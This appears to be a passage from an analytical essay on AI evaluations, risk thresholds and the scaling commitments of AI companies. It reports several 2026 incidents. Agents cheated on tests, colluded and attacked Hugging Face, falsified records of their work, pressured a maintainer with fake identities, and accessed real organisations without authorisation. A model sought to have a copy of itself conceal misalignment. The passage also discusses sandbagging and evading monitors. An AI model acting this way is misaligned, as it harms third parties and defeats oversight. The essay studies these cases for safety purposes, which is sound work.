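The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. But they may help explain why people disagree about the same records. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail almost every time, while their reliability on short tasks may have improved much less. METR's horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November, so the gap at 50% success would grow by a factor of about 1.9 in a year. The gap at 80% would grow far faster if METR's 80% horizon grew at the same rate. Naam is probably right that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmarks, but at 50% success it is still improving quickly.

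### Slow agents and faster research

Naam's figures also don't refute METR's study of Anthropic, because research can speed up a lot even while agents remain unreliable on long tasks. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of 24 jobs of 15 minutes each and two hours of thinking and meetings. An agent does each job correctly 80% of the time, and the researcher needs three minutes to check each result. Checking takes 72 minutes, and redoing the failures by hand takes another 72. With the two hours that AI doesn't help with, the day's work takes about 4.4 hours, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast even though the agent never has to complete a task longer than 15 minutes.

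This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about assistance being the main cause. It also fits the results of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which tested agents without assistance. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own AI reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats.

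Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A person could also have corrected several of these failures in a few minutes, for instance by telling the agent to go back to its first idea and find better data. So an agent that is useless when left alone on a six-day project may still save a researcher several days.

The claim that AI progress as a whole has sped up is the weaker part of this reconciliation. OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier progress on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index came to 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, and the two periods overlap.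 Much of the increase in agent use is too recent to have affected finished models, so the index may rise faster later. For now, the evidence for a roughly twofold speed-up comes from Anthropic.

Both companies' indexes also rely on tasks that are easy to grade, so they could overstate progress in research as a whole. But they can miss progress too. Rodriguez reports that METR has observed AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

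## What a coding score leaves out of a risk estimate

Even with an exact measurement of an agent's coding skill, a government could not estimate how much harm to expect from the agent. Harm also depends on how often the agent or its user attempts something harmful (propensity), what the agent can access, what safeguards might stop the attempt, and how much damage follows if they fail.

An invented example shows how these factors combine. A company runs an agent a million times in a year. The agent attempts something harmful in one run per 100,000, which makes ten attempts. Half of them succeed, and safeguards stop 90% of the successes before they do any damage:

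1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 harmful events a year

| Change to the example | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| The agent succeeds at 80% of its attempts | 0.8 |
| Safeguards stop only 50% of successes | 2.5 |
| Both of these | 4 |
| The agent makes attempts ten times as often | 5 |

A coding test mainly helps estimate the success rate, which can at most double here, from 50% to 100%. Attempts could become ten times as common, and so could successes that get past the safeguards. But if a weaker agent succeeded in only 1% of attempts, better skills could raise the expected harm a hundredfold. Ability is therefore the most informative factor while models are bad at the dangerous task, and it becomes less informative as they improve.

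The factors also affect each other. A more skilled agent may be better at getting past safeguards, so the first two changes in the table could easily happen together. People also use good agents more. If the number of runs in the example grew 11-fold, as agent work per researcher did at OpenAI between May and October, the expected number of events would rise from 0.5 to 5.5 without any change in the agent's score.

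Propensity is difficult to measure when harmful attempts are rare. METR's time-horizon evaluations involve roughly a thousand runs. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, METR has about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. To have a 95% chance, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs that resemble the agent's actual use. A clean record in a coding test is therefore very weak evidence that an agent will behave well across a million runs.

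### Skills outside software

Ability also differs a lot between fields. In METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, scientific questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, and METR estimated that this field was about two years behind. The estimate is consistent with horizons doubling every four months, since a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or just under two years.

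Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double its time horizon, while models took about three months on one set of contest mathematics. METR says on its tracker that it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

The figure for visual computer use is quite uncertain because METR had little data on it. The main benchmark's creators attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so better tools might close much of the gap quickly. A short horizon in a field is weak evidence that AI will stay bad at it.

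A risk estimate should use the horizon for the hardest step that the agent must do alone. Attacking a server through typed commands requires no skill with a mouse, so agents' weaker visual computer use does not protect the server. That weakness might slow a fraud that involves filling in forms in office software, unless the fraudster filled them in by hand. Other schemes depend on persuading someone, and METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person when it described the limits of its method in January 2026.

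### Cyberattacks

Software skill is probably most useful for predicting danger in cybersecurity, because much of the work is the same. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, write programs and work out why they fail. Attacks also either succeed or fail, so they are as easy to score and train on as coding tasks.

AI's software and cyber skills have also grown at similar rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, estimates how long cyber tasks take experts and calculates time horizons much as METR does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The two series are not fully independent, because METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks and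 both organisations test many of the same models. Still, the software trend alone would have given a good idea of how fast cyber skills were growing.

That person might even have done better than someone relying on AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by eight, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after February, were well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

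AISI's test has the same problem as METR's at the top of its range. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), a cap AISI uses to keep results comparable between models. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

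AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. One represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete the second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This improvement came from a new version of a model AISI had already tested, so an evaluation of only the first version can soon be out of date.

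These networks had no defenders, and each exercise began with the attacker already inside. On a defended network, a clumsy attempt might alert someone who shuts the agent out. AISI says its evidence does not show how these skills would carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. In the example, cyber scores are good evidence that the success rate is rising but give little information about the share of successes that safeguards stop. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so the danger to a well-run organisation may grow much more slowly than the scores.

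### Biology

A coding score is a much worse guide to whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. That risk depends on what a person can do when working with AI, and part of the work is manual.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. About half, chosen at random, had access to the internet and to the best AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

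The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because hardly anyone succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one from those models is unlikely.

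On computer-based tasks, AI helped novices far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus.

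The results are compatible if AI helps a lot with planning and less with carrying out the plan. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Those with AI also had trouble getting correct answers from the models on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Newer models may well be better at that, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

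Time horizons would not have predicted either result. Better software skill could still raise biological risk indirectly, for instance if agents learned to run automated laboratories. The trial did not test this, so someone would have to measure it separately.

For misuse of this kind, propensity depends mostly on how many people want to make such a weapon and have the money and equipment to attempt it, which no test of a model can measure. The potential harm is also much greater than in most cyberattacks, so even a small increase in the chance of success may be unacceptable.

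### What agents did in July 2026

Researchers had little evidence about propensity and containment until several incidents in 2026 provided some. In July, during an OpenAI test of cyber skills, agents that should have been isolated from one another began to cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

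The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. They had found a way to cheat and mistakenly believed the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done.

A high score on coding or cyber tests would have correctly suggested that such agents could break into computer systems, but not that hundreds of them would work together to do it or that OpenAI's isolation would fail. METR's time-horizon tasks involve one agent working alone, while these agents passed work to one another, and some of their projects outlasted any one agent's run. A single agent's time horizon is therefore not an upper limit on what a group can do.

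*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the attack as a change from earlier incidents in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, none of which a coding score measures. Cotra, though a specialist, had assumed before helping to investigate that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers. In fact, some agents even risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

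Cotra also thinks the incident went more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin with the AI company itself. This is a personal judgement, and a takeover would still require agents to keep a hidden operation running inside a company, bring newer models into the operation, and compromise the people and systems looking for it. Cheating on a test does not show that agents would do any of this. The incident is stronger evidence for the narrower conclusion that agents can pursue an unwanted goal together, on a large scale, for days.

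Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the full report under the same title, spent only six days in total at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. Outsiders therefore learned a lot about what the agents tried to do but much less about why nothing stopped them sooner.

AISI had an incident of its own in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

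AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do at their best, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Evaluators often do this, and it makes sense for measuring ability. But it can make the test itself dangerous, because the agent has more access and fewer safeguards just as the evaluator asks it to attack something. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered this practice quickly enough as models improved.

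Real rates of misbehaviour depend heavily on such conditions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). That is one in 47,000, about twice the rate of attempts in the invented example. AISI's rate was one in 12, but its agents had internet access all along, while Anthropic's were supposed to have none and got it only because of a mistake in the set-up. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that AISI's agents were thousands of times more inclined to do harm.

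AISI's counts are also a poor basis for ranking the models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced each other, the nine are much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to misbehave would be.

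The three Anthropic incidents better illustrate how ability and propensity can differ. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it could reasonably assume at first that its targets were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that they were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model, an internal prototype, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The sample is small, but it shows that a newer model can behave better in the same kind of situation, so propensity need not get worse as ability improves.

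The remedy depends partly on whether an agent believes it is in a test. AISI still does not know when its agents understood that they were acting on real people. If they thought the scenario was fictional, clearer instructions and better-marked limits might prevent much of this behaviour, but if they knew it was real and carried on, training would have to change. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, but in others the agent exceeded them even though it had everything it needed.

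### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly base their safety rules on ability, even though risk depends on much else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. A capability threshold sets what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards or take other action.

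Older industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, and then mainly relying on the capability threshold to make decisions. In the invented example, this would mean calculating the highest success rate that keeps harm within the limit:

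highest acceptable success rate = acceptable events ÷ (attempts × share of successes that get past safeguards)

Suppose a regulator will accept one harmful event a year. If an agent makes ten attempts a year and safeguards stop 90% of its successes, it could succeed every time without exceeding the limit. If safeguards stop only half, the highest acceptable success rate falls to 20%. If the agent also makes ten times as many attempts, it falls to 2%. The capability threshold has then fallen by a factor of 50, even though the regulator accepts the same level of risk.

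Evaluators still use capability because they can test it before a release, and nobody can estimate the other factors nearly as well. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI has little history of accidents to learn from, and that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and weaknesses in society's defences. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and could easily do so because the numbers are uncertain.

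These are good reasons to prefer capability thresholds for now, but the other factors still vary. Koessler and colleagues worried that thresholds could be too strict because companies were asking only whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. The July incidents show that a threshold that seems cautious can also be too lax, if agents misbehave more often than its designers assumed or the barriers around them are weaker. Both incidents happened during testing, so safeguards that a company adds only when it releases a model would have come too late.

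Better incident investigations could help fill in the missing numbers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether agents worked together, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants them to determine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a company may want to release its next model before then.

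## How evaluators decide a model is dangerous enough to act on

The simplest way to clear a frontier model is to show that it lacks an ability the danger would require. This inference is called a rule-out argument, and it has five premises:

1. The danger requires a certain ability.
2. Any model with that ability could do the test tasks.
3. The model fails the test tasks.
4. The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that anyone else could get.
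5. The model did not fail on purpose.

Suppose evaluators worry that a model could run an AI company's research by itself. Such a model would have to complete projects that take people months, so it should also manage a programming job that takes two days. If it can't, evaluators don't need to run slow, expensive tests on months-long projects. This is why fairly ordinary programming tasks can provide some evidence about catastrophic risk. The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but any of them could be false.

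### Where the argument can go wrong

A model may be dangerous without the ability that the evaluators have in mind. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people, so a model could speed up research substantially even if it can't finish a long project alone. Agents working as a group can also exceed the limits of one agent working alone, as in the Hugging Face attack.

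The test may also be harder than the dangerous task in some way that is irrelevant to the danger. Models' abilities are much more uneven than people's. In his AXRP interview, David Rein said that models could answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, yet often failed at things only slightly harder than booking a flight. An evaluator who used a task like that as the easy test would have wrongly ruled out olympiad mathematics. Programming tasks are a better choice for dangers that consist largely of programming, but the evaluator still has to argue that the task is a step toward the danger.

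A model recorded as failing a task may still be able to do it. Some tests reject correct answers, and METR's standard method counts cheating as failure even if the model could have done the task honestly.

Evaluators may also not have tried hard enough to get a good performance from the model. In the system card for GPT-5 (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), OpenAI (2025) calls its evaluations a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability. The system card also reports that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave GPT-5 a set of agent tasks in biology. The public version, which has safeguards, refused every task, so testing it alone would have produced a score of zero. A version trained not to refuse did substantially better than experienced people and scored about 97% on one of the tasks.

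Trying harder to bring out a model's abilities can also lead evaluators to overstate them. In its early guidelines, METR tells evaluators to correct failures that a developer could easily fix, such as a badly designed tool. If evaluators excuse a failure that reflects a limit of the model, they credit it with too much ability. For a rule-out argument, overstating ability is safer than understating it, because evaluators are less likely to clear a dangerous model.

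### Models that recognise a test

A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need to recognise that it was being tested and have a reason to do badly, such as that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A model that recognises a test may instead try harder or cheat, and one that cheats to raise its score is probably not sandbagging on that task.

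A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for measuring propensity than for measuring skill. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being evaluated can get an excellent behavioural record without losing any skill. A high programming score is harder to fake, because the program has to work.

Evaluators look for sandbagging mainly in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some evidence suggests that this text is informative. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a study that gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from its chain of thought. OpenAI later added to its GPT-5 system card that monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.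 It also found that GPT-5 was poor at following instructions about what to write there. A model that can't control this text on request would probably struggle to keep a secret plan out of it.

How reliable a model's chain of thought is as evidence depends on how the developer trained the model. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. An outside evaluator can't tell from the finished model whether it was trained this way, and has to ask the developer.

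### Why a failure tells more than a success

Evaluators can rule out a danger when a model fails an easy test, but a pass doesn't establish the danger, because the test is designed to be easier than the dangerous task. How much they learn from either result depends on the test. In an invented example, evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. On a good test, a model with the ability passes 95% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time.

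| Test | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Good test | 0.6% | 51% |
| Saturated test, which 90% of harmless models also pass | 5% | 10% |
| Good test, but a model with the ability passes only half the time because it may sandbag | 6% | 36% |

On the good test, a failure removes nearly all of the suspicion that a model is dangerous. A pass raises the probability to about 50%, which is enough to justify investigating but isn't proof. On the saturated test, nearly every model passes, so a pass barely changes the evaluators' estimate. The new model may be no more dangerous than the last one, but evaluators no longer have a failed test to clear it. If a model might be sandbagging, a failure is about ten times less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

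OpenAI's tests of GPT-5's biology knowledge gave no clear result. The model did better than the median expert on one set of virology questions and worse on a set about faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway, mainly to prepare for later versions. This shifts the burden of proof, because the developer no longer waits for evidence that the model is dangerous. That is a sensible response to an inconclusive test as long as the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm. Stopping development on the same evidence would be much harder to accept.

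Anthropic ran into the problem with automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already faulted the company's February argument that the risk was very low, although the risk may well have been that low. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic still rated the risk as low but with noticeably less confidence.

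### GPT-5, August 2025

When METR evaluated GPT-5, arguments for ruling out threats still worked fairly well. METR considered three threats and judged all of them unlikely: that the model might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, that it might copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, and that it might sabotage research or systematically mislead the people testing it.

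The measured time horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, left a lot of room for error. If METR's contractors had worked 2.3 times as fast as usual, which ErnestScribbler considers possible, the true figure would have been about five hours, still only an eighth of a working week. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach when research involves waiting for computers.

The same high threshold limited what the verdict covered. METR could rule out a tenfold speed-up without ruling out a twofold one, and Anthropic's progress began to accelerate two months later.

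METR also checked whether the low score was genuine. AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", and METR says the answers made it more confident that neither the scores nor the monitoring results were misleading. Such checklists can provide facts that only the developer knows, such as how it trained the model's reasoning. But outsiders have few ways to verify the answers, so the fourth and fifth premises rested partly on trust in OpenAI. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

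### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

Ten months later, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a robust time horizon, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

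METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models on software and research tasks.

The verdict on Sol was therefore based on a comparison rather than a failed test. The best models already in use had not fully automated AI research, and Sol was not much better than they were, so it probably couldn't either. This inference is reasonable for one model, because full automation is far harder than helping people with their work, and a model that could do it would probably have stood out on OpenAI's other tests.

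Comparing each new model with the previous one becomes dangerous if evaluators keep relying on it. Suppose full automation lies ten small steps above today's best model, and each new model advances one step. Evaluators will find every time that the new model is not far ahead of the last, even when it reaches full automation. Relying on the long-term trend has a similar weakness, because it sets an expectation for the new model before anyone tests it. If progress had just sped up, a trend fitted to older models would underestimate the new one.

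The evidence also came largely from the company under review. METR had access to two versions of Sol, including a "railfree" one (presumably without the usual safeguards), and could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report. But OpenAI staff had to approve METR's text, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

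METR saw Sol cheat, conceal misbehaviour and show substantial awareness of the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that all this was so easy to see, because if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

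A fall in bad behaviour is good news if the developer has fixed the cause, so this argument doesn't treat every result as confirming the same fear. But the fall is bad news if training has taught the model to hide the behaviour. METR would need access to the developer's internal systems to tell which has happened, and it says that a traditional test before release can't provide this access. The argument is weaker when it moves from overt faults to hidden ones, because catching a model that cheats carelessly is only modest evidence that evaluators would catch one that cheats carefully.

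The July attack on Hugging Face, in which Sol played a small part, came within weeks of this verdict. The attack makes the reassurance about monitoring look premature, though it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about full automation.

METR's verdict did not determine how OpenAI released the model either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, says the company released the model first to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

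METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed looking at more than ability: how much AI is accelerating a company's progress, whether the company's training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, and whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm. Under this approach, an evaluator can still clear a capable model by showing that it wouldn't attempt the harm or that someone would catch it if it did. Both claims are harder to test than whether a model fails at programming.

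### An alarm at 40 hours

Rein had suggested a 40-hour time horizon as a rough point at which to worry about acceleration. When he recorded his interview in September 2025, models could do tasks of about two hours. At the rate he described, one doubling every seven months, the 4.3 doublings needed to reach 40 hours would have taken about 30 months. Press reports put the best models at about 40 hours in November 2026, after about 14 months, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

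OpenAI's records of much shorter tasks suggest that people can't yet reliably hand a whole week of work to an AI. If the warning was meant to signal that agents can replace researchers for a week at a time, it came too early.

Reports of 40-hour horizons may have come too late to warn of acceleration. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when the best published horizons were about three to five hours. AI may not have become the main cause of the faster rise until horizons were longer, but METR judged that it was the main cause by October 2026, before those reports appeared.

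A fixed number of hours therefore works badly as a trigger for drastic action, but it can still be useful for prompting closer study. For example, a policy could require a company whose model passes 40 hours to run a controlled experiment on its own researchers and let outsiders inspect its agents' logs. A false alarm would then take up some staff time, and a later correction to the human baselines would matter much less.

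### What the companies have promised

AI companies' if-then commitments are formal versions of such alarms. Writing down the threshold and the response in advance is meant to keep a company from deciding what counts as dangerous when a valuable model is already waiting for release. It also lets the company postpone expensive precautions until a model needs them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all have thresholds for AI research. In the table, Anthropic's thresholds come from the version that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's come from version 2, published in April 2025, which METR applied to Sol. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version.

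| Company | Threshold | Measure | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could stand in for all its research staff at competitive cost | Replacement of staff | Much stronger security and monitoring, alignment assessments, public risk reports |
| Anthropic | Two years' progress in one, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | Pace of progress | The same |
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Help to staff, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
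| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability or pace | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace, with no fixed number | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Replacement of staff | Stricter security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

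None of these thresholds is a benchmark score or a time horizon, so they avoid many of the errors in coding tests. But someone still has to estimate the pace of progress or judge whether an AI could replace a team.

The thresholds for pace also differ a lot. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but would be far below OpenAI's, which is fivefold. A model could therefore be rated "below Critical" despite a large acceleration. OpenAI's threshold would also be met late. If "several months" means three, a company going five times as fast would make 15 months' worth of progress at the old rate before it met the threshold.

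Anthropic tries to avoid this delay by counting a doubling that it either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, researchers have already done the work that produced the models, so a company that waits for the scores makes its safety decision late.

The planned responses differ as well, and Anthropic's became weaker on one point in February 2026. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

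A fair argument for the change is that if the most careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may produce the same dangerous models a few months later. But a commitment made in advance was supposed to hold despite competitive pressure. A company that promises to pause only when it is far ahead will rarely have to pause in a close race, and outsiders can't easily check how large its lead is.

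Anthropic's policy now relies more on goals with target dates. One was to find ways around its own safeguards for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target of January 2027 for this goal and reports that the company completed it on 6 October 2026. Such a goal is easier to verify than a promise of "adequate safeguards", at least if Anthropic publishes the comparison. But reaching the goal doesn't show that the safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic would not have had to stop anything if it had missed it.

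In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi doubts that companies will follow any of these documents exactly. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. This flexibility may lead to better decisions when the company is well informed and honest, but it leaves outsiders with few firm commitments to hold the company to.

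### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's threshold for pace got its first serious test in autumn 2026. In its August risk report, the company said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

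On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted report. Her claim doesn't contradict the researchers' July view, because she was judging the situation in the autumn, with newer models in the data.

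The difference between 1.97 and 2 can't settle the question, because the confidence interval around METR's later estimate of 1.9 is wide and asymmetric. Depending on how one treats the interval, the probability that the true figure is above 2 is roughly 40% to 55%.

A larger disagreement comes from the policy's wording. In Cotra's summary, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that AI caused the change. On that reading, METR's findings meet the threshold or come very close. But Zinner reports that the policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which implies that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The current pace, at 1.9 times the old rate, is about 1.6 times as fast as that,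 well short of a doubling. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, though the published evidence doesn't prove it. For someone who wants early warning, it is probably the better one, because the other requires estimating how fast a company would be moving without its own tools, which nobody can observe.

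Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR on 5 November, saying that many of its conclusions matched his own and promising a report on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a further amendment that it had met the threshold.

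The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not based on observations of current ones. It therefore accepted that the threshold was met, but did not accept Cotra's claim that the evidence already showed this. In the system card for its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

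Acting on expectations fits the purpose of an early warning, and Anthropic had a good reason to do so. It admitted in the 2 November filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and didn't specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, so the public learned of the decision from a document written for prospective investors.

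### What Anthropic did next

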